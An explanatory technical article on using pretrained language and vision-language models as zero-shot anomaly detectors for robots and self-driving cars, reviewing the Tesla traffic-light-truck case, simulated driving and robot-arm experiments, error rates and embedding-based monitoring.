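# Pretrained foundation models as zero-shot anomaly detectors for robots, quadrotors and autonomous vehicles

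## What counts as an anomaly, and how a pretrained model can spot one

Robots that work outside a laboratory eventually meet situations that their designers never recorded. A runtime monitor watches a robot in operation and raises an alarm when this happens, so that the robot can switch to a fallback, which is a safe action that replaces its original plan, such as landing elsewhere. For years engineers built these monitors from the robot's own training data. More recently they have turned to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad internet-scale data and reused for many tasks. Large language models (LLMs) are foundation models that read and write text. Vision-language models (VLMs) also take images, and answer in text. Foundation models appeal to engineers because internet-scale data cover many situations that no robot's log contains.

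### Traffic lights on a truck

Two incidents with Tesla cars are the standard examples in this line of research. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* describes the first, from 2021, in which a Model 3 followed a box truck at about 80 mph while the car's dashboard display showed a constant stream of traffic lights flying out of the truck and over the car. The truck was carrying traffic lights, all of them switched off. In the second, a Tesla mistook a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real sign.

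Accounts differ on how serious these incidents were. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) write in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* that the driving system disengaged in the truck case and that the billboard caused dangerous phantom braking. Futurism noted in *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* that the car behind the truck never seemed to brake as it would for a red light. The truck incident may therefore have been more odd than dangerous.

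It is hard to say which part of the car was at fault. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, lists the AI as the cause, but that AI has several components and each worked as designed. The object detector, which finds and labels things in the camera image, correctly reported traffic lights, and the planner obeys traffic lights, as it should. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that common driving datasets do not separate working traffic lights from ones that a car should disregard, so the detector would not have learned the difference in training. The car misread how the lights related to the truck, and no component was designed to check that.

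Standard safety engineering doesn't close this gap easily. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out how each learned component could contribute to them, and write safety requirements for that component. A detector that must find traffic lights and a planner that must obey them would both pass, unless someone had thought of the truck in advance. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues for this reason that a monitor should judge the competence of the full decision-making system. In its example, a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away will probably be unaffected, but one that misses a nearby tree can crash.

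### Five terms that come apart

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the data used to train or test a system. Sinha and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the field has no agreed precise definition, and they distinguish two meanings. Under distributional shift, the whole population of inputs changes. One form is covariate shift, in which the inputs $p(x)$ change but the relation of labels to inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same, as when a drone's vision model is trained on daytime images and the drone then flies at night. Functional uncertainty concerns one model and one input. A model can fail on a rare input, even if the population has not changed, because the training set held too few like it. Hodge and colleagues also consider the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers claim safety. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that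 domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may still be OOD for the car's sign detector.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that defining out-of-distribution (OOD) as "unlike the training data" is no longer useful for foundation models, because their pretraining data is so vast. In the work they survey, an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

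From here on, an anomaly means an observation that departs from a robot's normal experience, whether or not it is dangerous. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) flew a quadrotor over ground where a bicycle tire, a soccer ball and a drill were normal clutter. They then added a keyboard, which was an anomaly because it was new, even though it had no bearing on the landing.

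A semantic anomaly is a narrower kind of anomaly in which familiar things appear in an unusual combination whose meaning misleads the robot. The traffic lights on the truck are a clear example. The keyboard doesn't qualify because it was itself unfamiliar and didn't mislead the robot.

A hazard is a situation that can cause harm if the robot carries on. It can be something ordinary, such as a tree in a drone's path. It can also arise when the robot is sure of what it sees. Sinha and colleagues (2024) give the example of an aircraft that locates its landing pad with high confidence on a building that is on fire.

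Finally, a failure is something the robot does, and it can happen when no description of the scene would have predicted it. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a robot arm whose learned controller puts colored blocks into bowls. The arm failed in roughly 30% of episodes with nothing unusual on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for empty space.

VLMs may also confuse anomalies with hazards. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) labeled 610 artificially generated images as safe, anomalous, hazardous or both, and asked six VLMs to judge anomaly and hazard separately. GPT 4.1, given no examples, flagged 95% of the hazardous images as hazardous. Its reported precision (the share of its flags that were correct) implies that it also flagged about 43% of the images without a hazard. Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models mistake oddness for danger. In a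 second set of images, for example, models mistook ketchup on a person for blood. The conclusion is plausible, but the per-class scores don't show how many of the false alarms came from anomalous images and how many from safe ones. There is some evidence that their remedy of separating the two questions helps. On the second set, prompting for anomaly and hazard separately was significantly more accurate than an earlier prompt about danger alone.

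### What older detectors measure

Anomalies are rare, so engineers seldom have enough examples to train an ordinary classifier. Instead, the usual detector computes a score $s(o)$ that rises as an observation $o$ looks less normal, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. Engineers set the threshold using nominal data, which are observations recorded while the robot worked safely. If they set it at the 95th percentile of the nominal scores, about 5% of normal observations will trigger false alarms, as long as later conditions resemble the recorded ones.

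One family of methods scores the uncertainty of the perception model. The simplest version uses the model's class probabilities, but the model often assigns high probability to the wrong class on OOD data. Better versions estimate how well the training data determine a prediction, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. SCOD, which Elhafsi and colleagues use for comparison, gets a similar estimate from a single network by measuring how sensitive its predictions on the training data are to changes in its weights.

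Another family measures distance in feature space. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The detector summarizes the features of the nominal images by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores a new image with features $z$ by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The covariance term makes a departure count for more in directions in which normal images hardly vary.

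The remaining approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training set and does worse on others, so the anomaly score is the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one.

All three methods can miss the truck carrying traffic lights. The object detector correctly identifies the traffic lights, so its uncertainty can be low. Roads, trucks and traffic lights all occur in the nominal images, so the features can lie close to the mean. An autoencoder that can reconstruct a truck and a traffic light can also reconstruct both together with little error. None of these scores represents that the lights are cargo. On simulated driving scenes, anomaly detectors based on uncertainty or feature distance caught fewer than half of the anomalies.

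Elhafsi and colleagues tested the autoencoder on the robot arm by placing an extra object on the table. In 250 episodes the object resembled the blocks or bowls (a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks), and in another 250 it was a neutral object that resembled neither. The autoencoder flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the neutral objects. An LLM working from a written description flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects.

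### Three ways to use a pretrained model

That LLM received text instead of images, which is the oldest of the three arrangements. For the driving tests, Elhafsi and colleagues ran each camera frame through an open-vocabulary object detector, which searches an image for objects the user names in words. Its vocabulary paired objects with phrases such as "near the road". They put the resulting list into a prompt, and the LLM wrote out its reasoning about each object in turn before judging the scene, a method known as chain-of-thought.

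The LLM can't use anything the description leaves out. It took "house on the sidewalk" to mean a house blocking the way. In another case, it judged that a light brown fedora posed no problem for a robot looking for an orange bowl because the color words differ, even though the colors look alike. In two of the driving scenes, the LLM's verdict flipped when Elhafsi and colleagues reordered the list.

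A VLM takes the image itself, so it doesn't need a text description. Indukuri and colleagues compared the two inputs, using paragraph-long captions that they had checked for accuracy. Scores tended to be lower with captions, although the researchers had expected captions to help. GPT 4.1, for example, flagged 70% of anomalous scenes from images and 52% from captions. They suspect that the captions, written by a model that didn't know their purpose, omitted the details that mattered.

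The third arrangement uses the model's embeddings instead of a written answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and items with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. AESOP, the monitor that Sinha and colleagues (2024) built for their quadrotor, stores the embeddings of nominal observations and compares each new observation with the closest ones. This is essentially the old feature-space method with features from a foundation model, which were text features in most of their tests. It takes little compute because the model processes the observation once and generates no text.

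Embedding comparison also detects only anomalies in the strict sense, so hazard has to be assessed separately. A large distance means that the robot has not seen anything like this before, which is why the keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm. AESOP then passed the scene to an LLM, which classified the keyboard as harmless, and the quadrotor landed. A model can instead be prompted to assess novelty, danger or likely confusion.

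"Small", "fast" and "distilled" describe different properties of a model that are easy to confuse, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. A small model has few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A fast model has low latency, the time between sending an observation and receiving the answer, which depends on the model's size, how much text it writes and where it runs. A distilled model has learned to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

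### Degrees of zero-shot

All three arrangements are called zero-shot, meaning that the model's weights were not trained on examples of the anomalies it has to detect. They differ a good deal in what else the model is given.

The strictest zero-shot prompts give the model instructions and no examples. The robot arm's prompt was like this, though it did explain that the robot might mistake a similar object for a block or bowl, which is a large hint. The driving prompt included worked examples, among them a pedestrian with a bright green balloon that a car might take for a green light. Researchers usually call this few-shot prompting. It still counts as zero-shot in the sense above because the weights don't change, but the designers have shown the model what sort of trouble to look for. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the LLM's justifications often copied the reasoning in the examples,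 but that without examples its answers were more inventive and less relevant. Indukuri and colleagues found that four examples roughly halved GPT 4.1's false hazard alarms on their own images, but few-shot prompting did poorly on the second image set.

AESOP needs no examples of anomalies, but it does need a library of normal observations. It would not count as zero-shot under the stricter usage that Miyai and colleagues report, which allows no in-distribution images at all. The distinction matters little for a robot that has operated for some time, because the recordings already exist, but somebody has to collect them for a new robot or for an old one in a new place.

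Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on data for one task. If those data include the anomalies, detection is no longer zero-shot. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a particular robot, but Sinha and colleagues (2024) caution that fine-tuned models often do worse on OOD inputs, which are the inputs a monitor is meant to catch.

These degrees don't reflect what was in a model's pretraining data. The truck video, for example, has been public since 2021, and the training data of later models may well include written accounts of it.

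### Counting the errors

In the robot-arm test, Elhafsi and colleagues compared the LLM's alarms with what the arm then did in 250 episodes with a lookalike object on the table.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failed | 113 | 23 | 136 |
| Robot succeeded | 103 | 11 | 114 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 113/136 = 0.83. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, 103/114 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy averages the TPR with the share of normal cases correctly passed:

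$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{0.83 + 0.10}{2} \approx 0.46$$

Plain accuracy can mislead badly when anomalies are rare. The driving tests contained 50 anomalies and 1,585 normal observations, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 97% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

The LLM's usefulness as a monitor depends on whether the goal is to detect semantic anomalies or predict failures. All 250 scenes contained a lookalike, and the LLM flagged 216 of them, so its TPR for semantic anomalies was 0.86. Its score of 0.46 for predicting failure was no better than chance, partly because the arm often failed for no visible reason, and perhaps also because the prompt asked the LLM to flag any similarity "just in case".

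A high TPR on its own can be just as misleading. On the images of Indukuri and colleagues, without examples, the three-billion-parameter Ministral 3B had a TPR of 0.39 for anomalies and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 14B had 0.86. Most of this gain came from flagging more images of every kind, including normal ones. The FPR, inferred from the precision figures, also rose from about 0.31 to about 0.65, so balanced accuracy increased only from 0.54 to 0.61.

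## A language model watching a simulated car

The use of language models as runtime monitors for robots goes back largely to the driving experiments of Elhafsi and colleagues. They rebuilt the two Tesla incidents in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and tested whether an LLM could detect anything wrong from a description of the road. They used text-davinci-003, a large OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It was neither fast nor distilled, so the experiments show whether the ability exists but provide little information about how much time or computation it requires.

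### From camera frame to verdict

The monitor took a frame from the car's single forward-facing camera every half second, and the open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT turned it into a list of phrases. *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2022) builds this detector from a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained text encoder. It removes the step that merges the image encoder's outputs into one summary, and adds small networks that predict a box and a class for each output. The text encoder converts the user's phrases into embeddings, which replace a fixed list of classes. The detector can therefore search for objects it never saw labeled in training, though far from perfectly. On unseen classes, it reached an average precision (a combined score for finding objects and boxing them correctly) of 31.2% on a standard benchmark.

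OWL-ViT detects only what is described in the phrases it is given. Elhafsi and colleagues paired general objects with context phrases, so they had to foresee only the parts of each odd combination, not the combination itself. The context phrases matter a great deal because, as they acknowledge, the LLM treats "traffic light" as commonplace but "truck carrying a traffic light" as an anomaly. The detector therefore has to supply the relation before the LLM can reason about it.

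The prompt had the LLM answer four questions about each object on the list:

- Is it common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the car's behavior?
- Can the car drive safely in its presence?
- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe maneuvers?

The LLM then labeled each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. It did not receive the image, the car's plan or the output of the car's own perception system.

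The car's planner was a simple finite-state machine, which switches between a few fixed modes according to rules. It read the signs and lights that belong to the CARLA maps from the simulator's records. An object detector, YOLOv8, searched the camera image for any others, which is how the fake ones reached the planner. If YOLOv8 reported a stop sign, the car stopped at the nearest point on its route, even on a freeway. For traffic lights, the planner counted red, yellow and green pixels and obeyed the most common color.

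### Sixty-nine drives

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 cases by hand across the public CARLA maps, which include suburban, urban, rural and highway settings. Twenty were ordinary, ten with real stop signs and ten with working traffic lights. Another 16 had a billboard or poster showing a stop sign, and 18 had a truck carrying a traffic light. The last 15 had an airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane.

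They report that every edge case made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection. This is expected for the billboards and trucks, but it is less clear why an elephant in the next lane would stop a car whose planner reacts only to signs and lights, unless the detector mislabeled the elephant. The strange objects also test something different, because an elephant beside the car is plainly an anomaly but doesn't mislead the car as a picture of a stop sign does.

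In the results below, each drive with an anomaly also contributed normal observations from before and after the anomaly appeared. The last column gives the FPR when the researchers replaced OWL-ViT's output with correct descriptions.

| Type of drive | Anomalies | TPR | Normal observations | FPR | FPR, correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | none | n/a | 309 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
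| Ordinary traffic lights | none | n/a | 494 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 16 | 0.94 | 248 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Traffic light on a truck | 19 | 0.84 | 197 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Strange object | 15 | 1.00 | 337 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| All | 50 | 0.92 | 1,585 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The monitor missed four anomalies out of 50. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.81 and 0.97.

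The main weakness was ordinary traffic lights, which made up 31% of the normal observations but about 64% of the false alarms. Elhafsi and colleagues don't single out a cause, but the prompt is one possibility. Its only worked example of an anomaly was the green balloon. The LLM tended to copy its examples, so this one may have led it to flag traffic lights as anomalies.

One figure in the original table is wrong. It gives an FPR of 0.37 for all the ordinary drives together, but the two rows that make up this total imply

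$$\frac{309 \times 0.09 + 494 \times 0.46}{803} \approx 0.32$$

In the same table, the share of normal observations correctly passed is 0.68, which also implies a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.32. When Sinha and colleagues (2024) repeated the result without the strange objects, they gave an FPR of 0.26, which is consistent with 0.32 but not 0.37. The overall figure of 0.22 is unaffected.

### How much of the error was the detector's

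With correct descriptions, the LLM caught all 50 anomalies, and its false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.08. (The rows give about 0.07, but leaving out the strange-object drives gives 0.08, which may be how the printed figure arose.) False alarms fell from about 350 to somewhat over 100. So most of the monitor's errors started in perception, as Elhafsi and colleagues conclude.

OWL-ViT had learned from photographs, and CARLA's rendered images look different. It often described objects as "on a billboard" when the scene had no billboard, and in one case it labeled a real stop sign "image of a stop sign on a billboard". Elhafsi and colleagues suspect this happened because the lighting made the background look flat. Images from a real camera would probably cause fewer of these errors, but blur and glare would cause others.

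The LLM also made its own mistakes. It once flagged a "building by the road" because the building could block the car's view, but did not flag similar buildings elsewhere. It also failed to flag one of the stop signs on a billboard because a self-driving car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs", when the danger was that the car would obey it. Even with correct descriptions, the LLM flagged 15% of observations at ordinary traffic lights.

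The perfect score with correct descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct description of the truck already states that it is carrying a traffic light, and detecting this is a large part of what the monitor is for. The experiment shows that an LLM can tell which described relations matter to a driver, but not that any available system could have produced those descriptions.

### Against the older detectors

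Elhafsi and colleagues ran two older kinds of detector on the same drives. One was SCOD, which *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced as an add-on for any pretrained network. The other used the Mahalanobis distance. They set each detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on ordinary drives.

| Detector | TPR, billboards | TPR, trucks | TPR, strange objects | TPR, all | FPR, all |
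|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM monitor | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| SCOD | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The comparison with SCOD isn't quite fair, because SCOD raised about a third as many false alarms as the LLM and would have caught more anomalies at a lower threshold. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is fairer. Its overall FPR was almost the same as the LLM's, because it raised many false alarms on the drives that contained anomalies, but it caught only about half as many anomalies.

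SCOD did well only on the trucks, because the truck was often a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's perception system frequently failed to detect. Those scenes were hard to perceive as well as odd in meaning. The strange objects also looked cartoonish, which probably helped the Mahalanobis distance. The anomalies in this dataset are therefore not purely semantic, and a set of purely semantic anomalies would likely have been harder for both older methods.

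Elhafsi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using the ordinary drives to measure how well each monitor caught the object detector's mistakes, such as a wrong label or a box around nothing. They loosened the thresholds of the two older methods so that each raised false alarms about half the time. SCOD caught 80% of the detector's errors at a false positive rate of 0.46, the Mahalanobis distance caught 39% at 0.55, and the LLM caught 9% at 0.42.

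The LLM was thus considerably more likely to raise an alarm when the object detector was right than when it was wrong, which is worse than chance. This isn't surprising, because the LLM read a description from OWL-ViT, a different detector, and had no access to the output of the car's own detector. The description therefore wouldn't show that the car's detector had mislabeled a parked car. The two kinds of monitor detect different faults, and Elhafsi and colleagues recommend running them together. They didn't test the combination, and the two monitors' false alarms would add up unless they coincided.

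### One alarm is enough

The TPR and the FPR in these results use different units. Elhafsi and colleagues split each drive into intervals in which the anomaly was or wasn't in view. If the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, they counted the whole interval as one detection. They counted false alarms separately for each observation.

There is a good reason to count detections this way, because a robot needs only one alarm in time to act. But the rule makes detection easier the longer an anomaly stays in view. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, with probability $p$ at each observation. The chance that it "detects" an anomaly that stays in view for $n$ observations is

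$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

On the drives with anomalies, the language model's false positive rate was 0.12. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, random alarms at that rate would detect it at least once 72% of the time.

This overstates the role of luck. The same formula predicts a TPR of 0.99 for the Mahalanobis distance, which had an FPR of 0.37 on those drives, but its actual TPR was only 0.48. Frames half a second apart look alike, so false alarms cluster, with long gaps between them. The LLM's result with correct descriptions is also hard to attribute to chance, because it caught every anomaly at a very low FPR. Still, a TPR of 0.92 doesn't mean that the monitor recognized 92% of the frames that showed an anomaly, or that it did so early enough for the car to react. An alarm over a harmless building would also have counted as a detection if a fake stop sign was in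 view.

The ten drives with working traffic lights lasted about 49 observations each, so an FPR of 0.46 means roughly 23 false alarms per drive. Under the lenient rule, which counts by the interval, most of these drives would probably have been false alarms from start to finish.

Two later studies reused the same scenes, mainly to test embeddings, but also gave images directly to a VLM. Sinha and colleagues (2024) left out the strange objects and tested GPT-4V. It had a TPR of 0.97 and an FPR of 0.27 when it answered at once, and a TPR of 0.89 and an FPR of 0.10 when it reasoned first. They list the older LLM monitor at 0.89 and 0.26, which is the 2023 result under the interval rule, so the TPRs presumably all follow that rule. If so, GPT-4V, a newer model that saw the images, matched the older monitor's detection rate when it reasoned first, with less than half the false-positive rate.

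Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) scored every frame separately in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*. With nearly the same prompt as in 2023, GPT-4o flagged 33% of the frames that showed an anomaly and 3% of those that didn't. It did best on strange objects (62%) and poorly on trucks (30%) and billboards (12%). Both the scoring rule and the model had changed, from GPT-4V to GPT-4o, so the drop from 89% to 33% can't be attributed to the rule alone. But a monitor that flags a third of the anomalous frames could easily flag at least one frame in most intervals, so the two results are less contradictory than they seem.

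Ronecker and colleagues also read GPT-4o's explanations. It classed one billboard as normal, with the explanation that the stop sign on it was an important safety reminder. It correctly flagged one of the trucks, but for the wrong reason, that the vehicle was badly aligned, and it classed the traffic lights as normal. The researchers suggest that the model lacked context about what confuses a self-driving car, and that the rendered images may also have hurt its performance.

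### What an hour of driving would sound like

An FPR of 0.22 sounds tolerable until one multiplies it by the number of checks. At 2 Hz a monitor makes 7,200 checks an hour, which gives

$$7{,}200 \times 0.22 \approx 1{,}580$$

false alarms an hour, or about 26 a minute. With correct descriptions there would still be 576. GPT-4o's 0.03 would give 216. To bring the number down to one an hour, the FPR would have to be about 0.00014.

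There might well be fewer false alarms on real roads. The 1,585 normal observations amount to about 13 minutes of driving, and by design half of them came from drives centered on stop signs and traffic lights. An empty highway would give the model less to misjudge. An engineer could also merge consecutive alarms into one, or ignore any alarm that doesn't last for several frames. But false alarms come in runs, so ignoring brief alarms would remove fewer of them than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests, and it would delay the real alarms.

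How much these alarms matter depends on the fallback. If an alarm only makes the car log the scene or query a second model, 1,580 alarms an hour take up storage or computation. If an alarm makes the car brake, the monitor causes the same harm it was meant to prevent, which in the billboard case was braking for no reason.

### A robot arm that fails for its own reasons

The car failed by design because its planner obeyed whatever its detector called a stop sign. A fake sign led directly to an unsafe stop, so noticing the sign effectively meant predicting the failure. Elhafsi and colleagues used the robot arm to test what happens when an anomaly doesn't lead so directly to failure. The arm's controller, CLIPort, is a single learned network that takes an image and an instruction and outputs a movement. It was trained to imitate demonstrations of many tabletop tasks, including stacking blocks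 and packing household items, and its training data included many of the distracting objects in other tasks.

In 250 episodes, the table held only blocks and bowls. The others added either a neutral object, such as a honey dipper, or a lookalike, called a "semantic distractor". The LLM received descriptions taken from the simulator's records, because pretrained detectors performed poorly on the simulated images. The results therefore don't reflect object-detection errors, and the monitor would probably do worse on a real table.

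The LLM flagged semantic distractors 86% of the time and neutral objects 16% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The human baseline flagged all of the distractors and none of the neutral objects. The researchers had chosen the objects to look confusing or not, so the perfect human score mostly confirms that they chose well.

However, the LLM had predicted whether the arm would fail no better than chance with semantic distractors, and the same was true with neutral objects. It raised an alarm in 17 of the 114 episodes that failed (15%) and 22 of the 136 that succeeded (16%). The autoencoder wasn't useful either. It flagged 51% of failures and 50% of successes with semantic distractors, and 29% of failures and 20% of successes with neutral objects.

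The success rates explain part of this. The arm succeeded in roughly 70% of episodes with a clear table, 54% with a neutral object and 46% with a semantic distractor. So about two thirds of the total drop appeared with any extra object on the table, even one that didn't look like a block. A monitor that perfectly matches human intuition wouldn't flag neutral objects, so it would miss all of the failures they cause. Catching those failures would require information about the controller, which better reasoning about the scene wouldn't provide. Elhafsi and colleagues propose fine-tuning the LLM on data from the particular system, or connecting it more closely to the robot's states and actions.

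Semantic monitoring can still be useful for learned controllers. The arm sometimes mistook a lookalike for a block, as with the purple-headed spatula, and the LLM could predict that kind of failure. If the controller usually worked, fewer unexplained failures would obscure the ones the LLM can predict.

### Twelve photographs of real failures

Simulated scenes don't show whether the approach works on real roads. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 dashboard-camera images of situations that had reportedly caused failures in self-driving systems. These include a truck carrying traffic lights, another printed with stop signs, flags that a car mistook for traffic lights, salt lines that resembled lane markings, a horse-drawn wagon, and a police officer directing traffic by hand.

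They kept the 2023 design, in which OWL-ViT generates a description of the scene and an LLM reasons over it step by step, but replaced text-davinci-003 with four open models from 2023 and 2024. Two of these have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had to classify the scene as normal or anomalous and state its confidence as a percentage. The published results list "Anomaly" for all 48 answers, with confidences from 5% to 95%.

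| Model | Mean confidence | Images above 50% | Truck with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 11 of 12 | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 10 of 12 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 65% | 9 of 12 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 8 of 12 | 60% |

The means and counts are calculated from the individual scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave higher scores than the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, which derives from the same family. Nemotron gave a score of 18% for the truck with traffic lights, the best-known semantic anomaly. Scores for the traffic officer also varied widely, with Mixtral and Nemotron above 80% and the other two models at 10% or less. Higher confidence isn't the same as better judgement, so these scores don't show that small models are as good as large ones at this task. A score of 5% confidence in "Anomaly" is also ambiguous, because it could indicate near-certainty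 that the scene was normal or just low confidence in the answer.

More seriously, there were no normal images, so Loukas and colleagues cannot give a false positive rate. A program that always printed "Anomaly, 100%" would have ranked first in the table. The false positive rate would be the most useful figure to have, because false alarms were the main problem in 2023.

The detector's vocabulary also supplied much of the answer. Besides ordinary road objects, it included 12 phrases written for the 12 images, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" and "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". Loukas and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for these phrases, reasoning that rare anomalies may matter even when the detector's confidence is lower. Nobody can write such phrases for an unforeseen situation. The 2023 vocabulary made for a fairer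 test because it combined general objects with general places.

Some of the descriptions left out the thing that had fooled the car. The flags had bold red and yellow parts that looked like signals, but the text described them as "a vertical white promotional flag banner". Three models still gave it 60% or more. All four gave at least 80% to a train passing a railway crossing, which most drivers would consider ordinary. The car's perception system had mistaken the wagons for buses, but the text didn't mention this. High confidence in these cases suggests that the models were inclined to call things anomalous, more than that they had found the cause.

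This work improves on the 2023 work by using real photographs and by providing evidence that small open models can at least produce sensible verdicts from a good description. It does not test whether those models can avoid flagging normal scenes as anomalies.

Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) built *SENSE-VAD*, a benchmark of mostly simulated CARLA videos that show socially odd situations, such as a child running away from a guardian or a dog leaving its owner. The benchmark also includes normal scenes. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM with four billion parameters, on 220 frames with an anomaly and 80 without, asking it four questions about each frame. Averaged over the questions, the model reported an anomaly more often in normal frames (76.2%) than in anomalous ones (67.6%). When asked directly whether anything dangerous or unusual was happening, it answered yes for every frame.

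Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the people but misses how they relate to one another. They may be right, but each question concerned a single still frame, which often can't show whether a child is running from an adult or ahead of one. These scenes are also subtler than a stop sign on a billboard. Answering yes to every frame is harder to excuse, and it repeats the 2023 problem in a more extreme form. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) similarly found that prompting alone often missed critical driving anomalies and produced false alarms, which is one argument for fine-tuning a detector on driving scenes.

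The 2023 study sampled a frame every half second, but that doesn't mean the model could answer within half a second. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the response time of a seven-billion-parameter VLM to about 500 milliseconds, fast enough for 2 Hz. They did this mainly with a more efficient attention computation and with quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. The unoptimized model was about 50 times slower on the same hardware. The choice of number format was critical, because with a different four-bit format, NF4, the model's recall (another name for the TPR) fell to 10.6%.

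## Comparing each scene with past experience

Querying a language model about every camera frame is slow, and in the driving tests it also raised too many false alarms. AESOP, the quadrotor monitor of Sinha and colleagues (2024), queries a large model only after its low-compute embedding detector raises an alarm, while the controller keeps several escape routes open.

### Building the detector

The detector needs a library of nominal observations, which engineers prepare before the robot sets off. In the text version of AESOP, each observation becomes a short prompt that describes the robot, its current task, the monitor's job and the objects in view. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector $e_i$, which the system stores in the library $\mathcal{D}$. Sinha and colleagues found that the prompt needed this context, because embedding an object's label alone failed to capture how the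 object related to the robot and to the other things around it.

In operation, the same model embeds the current observation as $e_t$. The simplest anomaly score looks for the closest match in the library:

$$s(e_t; \mathcal{D}) = -\max_{e_i \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The minus sign makes the score rise as the observation becomes less familiar, so a perfect match scores −1.

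The threshold comes from the library too. If the system scored a stored observation against the whole library, the observation would match itself and always score −1. AESOP therefore scores each one against all the others, and takes the $\alpha$-quantile of these leave-one-out scores:

$$\tau = \inf\left\{ q : \frac{\left|\{\, i : s(e_i; \mathcal{D} \setminus \{e_i\}) \le q \,\}\right|}{N} \ge \alpha \right\}$$

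Here $N$ is the number of stored observations, and $\tau$ is the lowest value with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the normal scores at or below it. Sinha and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 0.95$.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a car's library holds three scenes, with two numbers each instead of the usual hundreds: an empty road $e_1 = (1, 0)$, a road with a parked car $e_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a road with a parked van $e_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the dot product:

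$$e_1^\top e_2 = 0.80, \qquad e_1^\top e_3 = 0.60, \qquad e_2^\top e_3 = 0.96$$

The leave-one-out scores are −0.80 for the empty road and −0.96 for each of the other two scenes. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and only three scenes, all three scores must be at or below the threshold, so $\tau$ is the highest score, −0.80.

Suppose the car encounters a scene with embedding $(0.96, 0.28)$. Its closest match is the empty road, with a similarity of 0.96, so it scores −0.96 and passes. Another scene, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, has a best similarity of 0.28, so its score of −0.28 exceeds the threshold and triggers an alarm.

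If the engineers had never recorded the empty road, the two remaining scenes would give $\tau = -0.96$. The scene at $(0.96, 0.28)$ would then have a best similarity of about 0.94 and trigger an alarm, although the scene is unchanged. A gap in the records both removes a possible match and tightens the threshold.

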